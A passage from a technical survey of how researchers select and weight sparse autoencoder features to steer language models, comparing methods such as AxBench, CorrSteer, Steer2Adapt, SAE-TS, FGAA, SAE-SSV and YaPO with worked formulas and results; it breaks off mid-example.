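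The two papers also average in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both answers zero, so the average is zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. This order never gives a lower score than AxBench's, and it gives a higher one whenever a steering method does better on the concept in some answers and better on the instruction in others. The filtered scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.602 for LoRA or the 1.075 for prompting, although the gap to prompting is so large that prompting almost certainly still scores higher.

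The filter can also raise the average score without improving steering for any concept. AxBench ties each concept to one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. If five concepts score 0.5 and five score 0.1, dropping the weak five raises the average from 0.3 to 0.5.

Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained or how well prompting did on them. In their general sample of features, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60%, and the best results here used a threshold ten times higher. The discarded concepts were probably harder for features, since the filter selects on that basis. Whether they were also harder for prompting and LoRA is unknown, so a fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain. For someone who needs a discarded concept, the filter is useful only as a sign that its feature is unlikely to work well.

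The output score helps predict how well a feature steers. Arad and colleagues steered with randomly sampled features and counted the promoted tokens in each generated text. Filtering by output score at 0.9 raised the count from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random changed it little. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the success measure use the same list of 20 tokens. The AxBench judge doesn't use that list, so the improvement from 0.293 to 0.546 is better evidence.

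### Choosing features with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the labels instead. For their partial rebuttal of AxBench, they replaced the labels that language models write with tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. They treated every feature as a detector for every tag and scored how well the two matched. The score is a version of F1, which combines how many tagged posts the feature catches with how rarely it fires on others:

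$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the tagged posts that the feature flags, $FP$ the untagged posts that it flags, and $FN$ the tagged posts that it misses. The weight $w$ corrects for how common the tag is. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, the chosen settings make a false alarm count about ten times as much as a miss. This strongly favours features that fire on the topic and almost nothing else.

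They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, applied a weak output-score filter, kept the best 50 feature–tag pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. In one example, with the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

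Prompting still did better, and it also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts. That suggests the tags are easier to work into an answer, so a LoRA score from AxBench is not quite the right comparison. The selection still seems to have a real effect, because on the concept rating alone, the selected features scored nearly as high as prompting on the new tags, while randomly chosen features with their original labels scored well below prompting.

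Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Features chosen by an observational score could therefore steer here, although choosing by AUROC had not helped in AxBench. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search all pairs of tags and features and keep the 50 best. Their results show that a dictionary contains some features that both detect and produce a topic, but there may be no such feature for a topic chosen in advance.

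The result may not carry over to every model either. It held at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had left out of their tuning, but they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Why observation cannot settle the effect

The success with forum tags does not show when an observational score can be trusted for steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen proved that such scores cannot in general determine what an intervention will do.

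Suppose an activation is $(x_1, x_2)$, and the two numbers are equal on every natural prompt. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. Their outputs are identical on every natural prompt, so every observational score is the same for both. But adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

Many other models fit the same observations. For any number $t$, the output

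$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

matches the natural data, because the bracket is zero whenever the two numbers are equal. But adding 1 to $x_1$ changes this output by $t$, which can be any size and either sign. More data of the same kind would not help, because natural prompts never separate the two numbers and steering does.

Guo and colleagues extend this to real interventions. If the average edit moves activations even partly in a direction along which natural activations do not vary, the observations are compatible with every possible first-order effect, unless something else is known about how the model responds. Their evaluation compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and in the median case nearly all of a steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts differed. Larger samples would cover more directions, so an edit would be less likely to fall outside them with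 millions of texts. Observational scores can still be useful under the theorem, but using them to predict the effects of steering requires an extra assumption. Anyone with access to the model can compute a gradient instead of making that assumption.

### The three parts of the gap

Researchers often turn an association into a prediction by fitting a linear probe and multiplying its slope by the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change. They split its difference from the gradient attribution into three terms:

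$$\text{probe-implied change} - \text{attribution} = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, $s$, comes from curvature. Suppose a feature has strength 0 on some prompts and 10 on others, and the output is 0 on the first group and 1 on the second. A straight line through these points has a slope of 0.1. But if the true curve is S-shaped and flat at both ends, a small change in the feature's strength at either end doesn't change the output.

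The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when the feature normally varies with something that the intervention doesn't change. In the example with two equal numbers, a probe on $x_1$ predicts a change of 1 even if the model uses only $x_2$. Something similar can happen when a dictionary spreads one concept over several features, or when the probe reads the last token of a prompt and the intervention also changes earlier tokens.

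The last term, $e$, matters for ablation, which sets a feature's strength to zero, because the size of that edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature has strength 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output responds to its direction at a rate of 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. Ablation then changes the output by −4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average effect of −2. Multiplying the average edit, −2, by the average rate, 0.5, gives only −1, since it leaves out the fact that the large edits fall where the model is sensitive. For ordinary steering, $e$ is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

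Guo and colleagues measured the gap using dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, completing patterns and adding numbers. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. For the features selected by their main observational score, the attribution was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's slope suggested. When they steered by a small amount, the effect matched the attribution almost exactly.

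They also ablated single features on held-out prompts and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. The gradient was right in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. Their probe read only the final token, so it predicted exactly zero for features that fire only earlier. These zeros counted as wrong, so the low figure does not mean that probes usually predict the wrong direction. A probe that covers all tokens avoids most of these zeros, but in their tests it still overestimated the effects.

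One example shows how far the rankings can diverge. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the observational score ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

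The choice of score also affected which features ranked highest. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, steering with every candidate at its maximum natural strength identified the feature with the largest effect. Gradient attribution had ranked that feature first in 16 combinations, the observational score in 3, and the size of the probe's slope in 1. On every task and model, feature sets chosen by attribution also had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation. Attribution's advantage over the more elaborate observational score was less consistent, and on Gemma 2 2B the observational score did better on average.

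Gradients are limited because they describe the effect of a very small change to a feature, while steering often makes a large one. At a feature's maximum natural strength, the attribution nearly always had the right sign, but at five times the maximum, the real effect usually differed from the attribution by more than half. The bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum. Another limit is that a log-probability is much simpler than a behaviour such as refusal, which unfolds over a whole answer.

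### Nominating by correlation, testing by intervention

Observational scores take little compute and interventions are informative, so one obvious design uses both. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) runs the model on a benchmark, records feature strengths on the generated tokens, and correlates them with whether each answer was right. It keeps running totals instead of storing the activations, so memory use does not grow with the number of examples.

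The simplest version steers with the one feature that has the highest positive correlation. A second version uses the best feature from every layer. A third keeps only those features that improve the model's performance on validation examples when used for steering. All three set each feature's steering strength to its average activation on successful examples, so it needs no tuning.

On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of 31 features passed the validation step for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. The other 26 MMLU-Pro features each had the highest correlation with correct answers in their layer but did not improve the answers, so the gap between the two kinds of score also appears on whole tasks.

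The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. HarmBench measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Selection | MMLU | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2% | 46.6% ± 2.8 | 54.4% ± 0.4 |
| Best feature overall, by correlation | 53.0% | 46.6% ± 0.8 | 53.6% ± 0.7 |
| Best feature in each layer, by correlation | 55.5% | 73.8% ± 8.8 | 40.3% ± 24.4 |
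| The same, after validation | 54.7% | 66.1% ± 20.2 | 53.1% ± 0.7 |
| Mutual information | 55.0% | 65.4% ± 14.3 | not reported |

Correlation and mutual information perform about equally well given this much variation, so the results only weakly support choosing one formula over the other. On this model, validation prevented the collapse on GSM8K but didn't raise the MMLU or HarmBench scores.

Refusals rose with almost no change on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. This is a much better tradeoff than O'Brien and colleagues got from a single refusal feature, although they used a different model.

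Some of the gain on MMLU probably comes from the model answering in the right format. Many of the selected features concern structured output. Features selected on MMLU also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 14.0% to 19.7%, more than features selected on MMLU-Pro did. Accuracy did not improve on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without answer options.

Cho and colleagues also measure the share of changed answers that became wrong. On MMLU, this was 21% for steering and 41% for fine-tuning, with about the same accuracy for both methods. The measure only covers damage on the benchmark used to choose the features, so it would miss off-target effects such as a change in the model's politeness.

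### Features that only work together

All these scores rate each feature separately. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests steering with the sum of the top $k$ features. On three tasks, including making text less toxic, steering improved quickly as $k$ grew, then levelled off or declined, under every observational score the researchers tried. Some later features seem to have cancelled the effects of earlier ones.

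The researchers also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Over 32 draws, some of the mixed sets beat the original top 100. This shows that the ranking isn't reliable enough to separate the 60th feature from the 140th, though it's unsurprising that a few sets would win by chance among so many draws.

Their explanation is that only some of the similar features that share a concept score highly. So they take a core of high-ranking features and add the features whose directions are most similar, giving less weight to less similar ones. The gains were mostly small. On Gemma 2 2B, success at reducing toxicity rose from 71.3% to 75.5% when they chose the core by mutual information, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% when they chose it by difference in means. Adding random features instead of similar ones did worse than the plain top $k$, which suggests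 that similarity matters.

Feature steering looks better in the same experiments than it does in AxBench. On Llama 2 7B, steering with a set of features chosen by difference in means reduced toxicity 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary difference-of-means vector. The tasks and measures differ, and AxBench steered with only one feature at a time.

### Predicting cost and side effects from geometry

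Effectiveness scores don't measure what else a feature will change. Two 2026 studies try to predict how a feature will behave from properties such as how many other features have similar directions. This requires only the dictionary. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units along the other.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the lowest strength at which a feature raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model, and weaker still on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that similar features share the target behaviour and add to the steering effect. Crowding roughly predicts how features rank by required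 strength, but not the strength itself, and it was no longer predictive in the deepest layer they tested in the smaller Gemma model. Their refusal detector caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the measured strengths are probably too high.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and recorded whether each feature changed the output in a consistent direction across texts, and how many features in a later layer moved with it. In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features moved, with a rank correlation of 0.47. If that pattern holds more widely, the features that are easiest to steer may also disturb the most other features, but nobody has yet shown both effects on the same features.

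The best predictor differed in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was how strongly a feature's direction acts on the token predictions. In Gemma 2 2B, all the predictors were weaker. Duan then trained a model on several easily computed properties and used it to sort new features into clean and messy groups. In GPT-2, the clean group was both more consistent and less disruptive. In Llama, it was only less disruptive, with about a quarter less spread for the same effect on the output. In the small model Pythia 70M, it was only more consistent.

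The sorting therefore takes little work only after someone has steered with a few hundred features in the same model to train the predictor. The score also counts changes in other features, which may not cause a change that a user would notice.

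## Searching for the strengths of a few chosen features

The number of possible combinations of strengths grows quickly with each added feature, so a person can choose the features and have an algorithm find the strengths. Every direction in the result still has a name, and the algorithm has only a handful of numbers to fit.

### Even one direction needs a search

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice of strength "largely heuristic", even for a single difference-of-means vector. Its theory gives an upper limit, beyond which the model puts its probability on only a few tokens or ignores the prompt. Practitioners still have to search for a suitable strength between zero and that limit.

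The layer matters too. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched over layers and strengths for one direction at a time. A wide range of settings worked for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result. With the same number of trials, an algorithm that used earlier results to choose its next setting found good settings more reliably than a regular grid. Searching only the 15 layers where the contrastive examples agreed most on a direction cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average.

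Robertson and colleagues conclude that steering often fails because nobody has found the right settings, even though a useful direction exists. AxBench tries 14 strengths but fixes the layer in advance, so it could miss settings that work only within a narrow range.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fixes five directions for each domain and searches for new strengths on each task. The directions are the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, for reasoning tasks, and include fairness and sycophancy for safety tasks. They come from contrasting prompts, such as instructions to act organised or careless, rather than from a dictionary. Steering adds a weighted sum of the directions, as it would with features.

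In each trial, the algorithm picks five coefficients between −2 and 2, steers the model with them and scores its answers on 12 examples. A negative coefficient suppresses a trait. Trying nine values for every coefficient would take 59,049 trials, but Steer2Adapt uses 400.

The algorithm spreads the first 50 trials fairly evenly over the whole range. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried combinations on the assumption that similar combinations get similar scores. For each combination, the Gaussian process gives a predicted score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near combinations already tried and larger further away.

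To choose the next trial, the algorithm looks for the combination with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which the new score $f$ would beat the best score so far, $f^*$, counting a worse score as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}[\max(f - f^*, 0)] = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable. Suppose the best score so far is 5. One combination has a predicted score of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, giving an expected improvement of 0.20. Another has a predicted score of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2, giving an expected improvement of 0.57. The algorithm tries the second because it might be much better than anything found so far.

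It then adds the result to its data, refits the Gaussian process and chooses again, 350 times in all. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) calls expected improvement the most common rule for choosing trials. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025) uses the same rule to set strengths for a preselected group of neurons, starting from 10 random trials.

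Bayesian optimisation needs only a score for each trial, not gradients. It gets harder as the number of strengths grows, so researchers who fit thousands of weights usually train them with gradients instead.

### What Steer2Adapt rewards

About half of the 12 examples are ones that the model gets wrong without steering, and the rest are ones it gets right. The objective treats the two groups differently:

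$$J = \sum_{\text{wrong}} \Delta \log p \;-\; \sum_{\text{right}} \left(20 \cdot \text{flip} + 10 \cdot \text{drop}\right)$$

For each example the model originally got wrong, $\Delta \log p$ is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer, typically between 1 and 3. For each example it originally got right, "drop" is 1 if the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrinks noticeably, and "flip" is 1 if the model's answer becomes wrong. Han and colleagues chose these large penalties so that the search would not correct some answers by making others wrong.

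Each penalty is larger than the gain on any one example, but not always larger than the total gain. If six wrong examples each gain 2, the total of 12 outweighs one drop in confidence but not one flipped answer, which normally also counts as a drop and carries a penalty of 30.

### How much the search gained

Han and colleagues tested nine tasks on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering raised scores in all 27 combinations of task and model, by a reported average of 8.2% relative to the unsteered score. The average gain was about 4.6 points and the median was 2.7. The largest gain was on refusal in Mistral 7B, where the score rose from 49.7 to 79.2. The score for code on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.1 to 72.3.

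Steer2Adapt beat every other method tested, including prompting and difference-of-means vectors, in 18 of the 27 combinations. It beat steering with the best single direction in 24, and its average lead over all 27 was 2.8 points. This doesn't quite show that combining directions helps, because the search for the best single direction covered only 20 settings (five directions at four strengths), while the combined search covered 400. A fairer test would give both searches the same number of trials.

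The choice of directions also mattered, though perhaps less than expected. When the researchers used the safety directions for reasoning tasks on Llama, the code score still rose from 59.1 to 65.4, but social reasoning fell from 72.3 to 69.5. So some of the gain on code may come from searching over almost any set of directions.

The strengths would have been hard to guess from the directions' names. To reduce social bias, the search turned the fairness direction down and relied mostly on the honesty direction. The best strengths for the same task also differed between models. Alongside the gains, accuracy on a set of grammar tests fell by a modest 2.4% on average.

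### One Eiffel Tower feature or eight

Experimenters tried to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with dictionary features by making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct talk about the Eiffel Tower, but they had less success. They found 19 features for the tower by searching labels and reading the top examples, leaving out features for Paris or for towers in general.

They started with one feature in a middle layer and tried a range of strengths on 50 instructions. The best strength was about twice the feature's largest value on ordinary text, far below the ten times that worked for the bridge, and only strengths close to it worked. They scored the responses with AxBench's three ratings and their harmonic mean, using an open model from OpenAI as the judge. On 400 instructions, the steered model scored 0.44 out of 2, while the unsteered model scored 1.67 when its prompt told it to mention the tower.

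Clamping the feature and penalising repeated words improved the answers. The experimenters then used Bayesian optimisation to set the strengths of two features, and later of eight features across four layers. Both combinations scored only slightly higher than the single feature. Their answers were more fluent and followed instructions better, but mentioned the tower slightly less.

This search was harder than Steer2Adapt's. Steer2Adapt scores the probabilities of known answers, so repeating a trial gives the same result. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, each trial was one randomly sampled answer to one instruction, so the same strengths could score 1.5 on one trial and 0 on the next. A score of zero also didn't show whether to raise or lower each strength, so the experimenters subtracted a small penalty from zero scores, based on how repetitive and how surprising the text was. They also retested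 the most promising combination every five trials, and in their final choice they favoured combinations with a good predicted score and little uncertainty.

These precautions reduce the risk that the strengths were chosen because of a lucky answer, but the search may still have missed a better combination. The other likely explanation is that the features were redundant. The features in two of the layers shared several of their top examples, so turning up the second may have added little. The results don't show which explanation is right, and they cover only one concept.

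Eight features can work clearly better than one when they are less redundant. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they learned in training. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, some single features changed more answers than a large set of features chosen by mutual information.

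Zhang and colleagues then turned up each candidate separately and recorded which other features rose most. From the layer where steering worked best and the layers before it, they kept the features that many others activated. This left eight features, which worked better together than any one did alone.

### Why strengths depend on each other

The simplest reason to tune strengths together is that directions overlap. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding one unit of each moves the activation by $1 + c$ along both. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a similarity of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert tones at one layer, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. Adding one unit of each direction would therefore move the activation by 0.55 along both directions in the first pair and by 1.46 in the second. To move it by exactly 1, both strengths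 would have to be 1.82 for the first pair and 0.68 for the second, so a strength tuned on one direction alone would be wrong for either pair.

When the overlap is small, tuning each direction separately can work. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined vectors for output language, shorter answers and compliance with harmful requests. They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Adding two vectors steered both attributes at once when each vector had its own best layer and strength. Adding all three partly worked.

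Combinations were less reliable when the directions were more similar, as those for language and conciseness were in later layers. Successful combinations could still produce flawed text. Kang and colleagues give the example of an answer about vaccination that was short and in German, as intended, but contained basic grammatical errors.

Overlap is easy to calculate, so a person could correct for it. But the model's later layers also process the combined activation nonlinearly, so one feature may switch off something that another depends on, even if their directions don't overlap.

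### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far the effects of features are from adding up. They switch different subsets of features on and off, and measure the behaviour $g(S)$ for each subset $S$. Then they fit the best additive model, which has a baseline and one fixed effect per feature:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

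The *additivity residual* is the share of the variation in behaviour that this model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(S) - a(S))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}$$

Suppose features A and B each raise a model's accuracy by 4 points when used alone. The table shows three possible results of using both, with equal weight given to all four subsets of A and B.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Additivity residual |
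|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| B repeats what A does | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| The effects cancel | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the best additive model has a baseline of 1 and an effect of 2 for each feature. It predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5, so every prediction is off by 1 and the mean squared error is 1. The variance of 0, 4, 4 and 4 is 3, so the residual is one third. Adding a term for the pair would reduce the residual to zero.

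The first three results are the same in every row, so testing A and B separately can't show which row is correct. The fitted effect of 2 also differs from the 4 points that each feature adds alone. A low residual means some additive model fits well, but its effects may not exactly match those measured by testing each feature alone.

### Sixteen features at once

For their steering test, Ma and colleagues took 16 features that CorrSteer had selected by correlation with correct answers, each from a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the published strengths and only switched features on or off, which gives 65,536 possible subsets. They measured accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions for 1,024 of these subsets, then used half of the subsets to fit their models and half to test them.

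On the test half, the additive model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the measured accuracy. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.779 and cut the estimated residual from 0.642 to 0.389, so the pair terms explain much, but not all, of what the additive model misses.

Adding pairwise terms to the additive model raised the correlation from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry, but lowered it from 0.506 to 0.416 in law and slightly in maths. The model with pairs has 137 coefficients to fit from 512 subsets, compared with 17 for the additive model, so it probably overfitted in some subjects. The estimated residuals include this fitting error, so they somewhat overstate the true interactions.

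The effects of features were much closer to additive in the researchers' other tests, where they removed naturally active features from a single layer on tasks such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject. Across six tasks and three models, the median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082. The additive model ranked subsets of features with an average correlation of 0.978, and including interactions between pairs raised this to 0.996.

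Several differences could explain the gap. The steering test changed 16 layers, so each edit altered the activations that later edits acted on. It also counted correct answers, which can change abruptly, while the other tests measured scores for particular tokens, which change smoothly. The size of the edit matters too, since halving the amount removed from each feature in the removal tests lowered the residual in eight of nine settings.

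A person adding features one by one can therefore expect the effects of small edits in one late layer to roughly add up. With stronger steering across several layers, each new feature may change the best strengths for those already chosen, so the person has to retest the whole combination and retune the earlier strengths. Keeping only features that help individually also misses pairs that work only together. Testing 16 features singly and in pairs takes 136 runs even with one strength per feature, which is tedious for a person but easy to automate.

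## Optimising weights across the whole dictionary

A whole dictionary can have 65,000 features, even for a small model such as Gemma 2 2B. To set weights across all of them, researchers need either a formula that gives every weight at once or a gradient that shows which way to move each one. In the earliest of these methods, a person still names the feature to raise, while in more recent ones the person supplies only pairs of better and worse answers.

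### Aiming at one feature

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how features affect a model's output. They steered Gemma 2 2B with one feature at a time, ran the resulting text back through the model, and compared the average feature strengths with those on unsteered text. One feature fires on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually follow the month.

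Their method, SAE-TS, learns how steering vectors change features and then works backwards. They took 50,000 steering vectors from the directions of a larger dictionary and set the strength of each so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. For each vector $v$, they recorded the change in all 16,384 features of a smaller dictionary. Then they fitted a linear model that predicts these changes, minimising the squared error:

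$$\hat{y} = vM + b$$

Column $M_j$ of the matrix shows how feature $j$ responds to each number in $v$. The bias $b$ is the change that steering causes whatever the vector. Once a person has named the target feature, SAE-TS steers with

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

rescaled to length one. The first term is the direction that raises feature $j$ fastest, and the second counteracts the side effects common to all steering. Suppose $M_j$ is (3, 4) and the second term is (1, 0). Then $s$ is (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8), or (−0.45, 0.89) at length one. One unit of it raises the target by a predicted 2.2, against 5 for the first term alone, so the correction costs some of the intended effect.

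The pseudoinverse is the standard way to look for a vector that raises feature $j$ and changes no other feature. It did much worse than SAE-TS, with an average score of 0.12 against 0.36, even though the SAE-TS formula does not constrain the other features individually. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the training data already account for side effects. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the 0.5 limit at a low strength, so its recorded effect on feature $j$ is small.

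Each score is the product of two ratings from GPT-4o mini, one for reaching the goal and one for coherence, both scaled from 0 to 1. Over nine goals, such as anger, weddings and London, difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.22 and the target feature's own direction averaged 0.13. SAE-TS had a smaller lead on Gemma 2 9B, where it averaged 0.34, compared with 0.25 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.22 for the feature's direction. Difference-of-means vectors did better than SAE-TS on four of the goals there. SAE-TS also requires text from 50,000 steered runs for each layer where it is used, and it returns a dense vector without a list of feature weights.

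### Building the target from examples

SAE-TS still needs a person to pick the target. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead build the target from contrastive data. For the goal of love, they wrote ten examples such as "I love you" and ten such as "You mean nothing to me", then computed the difference in each feature's mean strength between the two sets.

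Their method, FGAA, filters these differences. It drops features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, because they dominate the differences without being specific to the goal. It also drops features that fire most strongly on the beginning-of-text marker. The few largest remaining differences become the target, and a weighted sum of their columns in $M$ replaces the single column $M_j$ in the SAE-TS formula. FGAA reuses the fitted $M$ and $b$, so it requires no new training. It also returns a dense vector, but a person can read the short list of features used to build it.

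On Gemma 2 2B, FGAA averaged 0.47 on the same nine goals, compared with 0.37 for SAE-TS in the same experiment, and had the best score on eight of them. On the 9B model, FGAA averaged 0.40 and SAE-TS 0.35, but FGAA had the best score on only four goals.

Part of this lead may come from tuning. For each goal, Soo and colleagues tried keeping between one and eight features and used the number that scored best on the measure they report, while SAE-TS always used one. They also tried steering away from features with negative differences, but this often made the results worse, so the final targets contain only features with positive differences.

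They also measured how steering affected the 2B model's MMLU accuracy. With every vector at length one, accuracy stayed near its original level up to a strength of about 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150, whichever method produced the vector. The best strength for the love goal was 80, which is within the range where accuracy fell. They ran MMLU with vectors for other goals, so the limit for love may differ, but a test that scores 33-token completions of "I think" could easily miss this kind of damage.

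### Training weights on a chosen subset

In *SAE-SSV*, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) cut the dictionary down before training the weights with gradients. They start from labelled texts, such as 10,000 film reviews split evenly between positive and negative. For each feature, they divide the variance in strength between the two groups by the variance within them, and keep the 128 features with the highest ratios. They then train 50 linear probes on random subsets of the texts, average the probes' weights, and keep only as many top features as they need to best separate the groups.

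The steering weights $v$ start at the difference in mean strengths on these features, scaled to length one. All other weights stay at zero. If $z'$ holds the feature strengths after steering, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the means of the two groups, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|z' - \mu^+\|^2 - \|z' - \mu^-\|^2 + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + 0.01 \sum_i |v_i|$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is a language-modelling loss that penalises degraded text, and the last term is a sparsity penalty. The first two terms seem to pull the activation towards the centre of the positive group, but their squares cancel:

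$$\|z' - \mu^+\|^2 - \|z' - \mu^-\|^2 = -2\,z' \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-) + \text{constant}$$

They always push the weights along the plain difference of means and never stop, so most of the limit on the weights and most of the change in their proportions has to come from the language-modelling term.

The ablation on Llama 3.1 8B fits this. He et al. gave the model negative film reviews and steered it towards positive ones. Including the language-modelling term raised the share of positive outputs from 28.6% to 63.2% and reduced the share that were incoherent or otherwise unusable from 43.3% to 13.3%.

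Before training, the weights reached only 13.7%, barely above the 12.3% without steering. Some of the large gain after training comes from stronger steering, unless He and colleagues scaled the untrained weights up to match the trained ones. The untrained weights have length one, while the ten largest trained weights alone have a combined length of about 9.

SAE-SSV had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. On Llama, its success rate for sentiment was 63.2%, compared with 45.6% for difference-of-means vectors. For making the model state falsehoods, it was 34.1%, compared with 31.2% for the best dense method. The same sentiment weights raised success from 20.2% to 37.8% on reviews from a different source, Rotten Tomatoes, but the share of unusable outputs also rose, from 16.7% to 28.7%.

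The result is a list of features with signed weights. The largest weight by magnitude for sentiment in Llama is −6.76, on a feature labelled "Negative sentiments towards characters in movies".

### A weight for every feature

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) skips the selection step and trains a weight for every feature in the dictionary, about 65,000 for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for the 9B model. It trains on preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. In the main experiment, the preferred answer is the one that suits a particular country.

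On every token, YaPO adds the weights $v$ to the feature strengths $f(h)$ of the activation $h$ and decodes the result:

$$h' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(f(h) + d\,v)\big) + \big(h - \mathrm{Dec}(f(h))\big)$$

The second bracket is the SAE's error term, added back unchanged. The sign $d$ is +1 or −1, drawn at random for each batch. The weights should favour the preferred answer when $d$ is +1 and the other answer when $d$ is −1, so training has to find weights that work in both directions.

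Let $p$ be the original model's probability for an answer and $p'$ the steered model's. The shift in preference is

$$G = \log\frac{p'(y_w)}{p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p'(y_l)}{p(y_l)}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d\,\beta\,G)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The objective printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, minimising it would favour the wrong answers, so the formula above follows the paper's description of the training instead. The model and the dictionary stay fixed throughout.

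### One update with small numbers

Suppose a dictionary has four features, only one token matters, $d$ is +1 and $\beta$ is 1. Steering raises the preferred answer's log-probability from −10 to −9.4 and lowers the other answer's from −9 to −9.2. Then $G$ is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.37.

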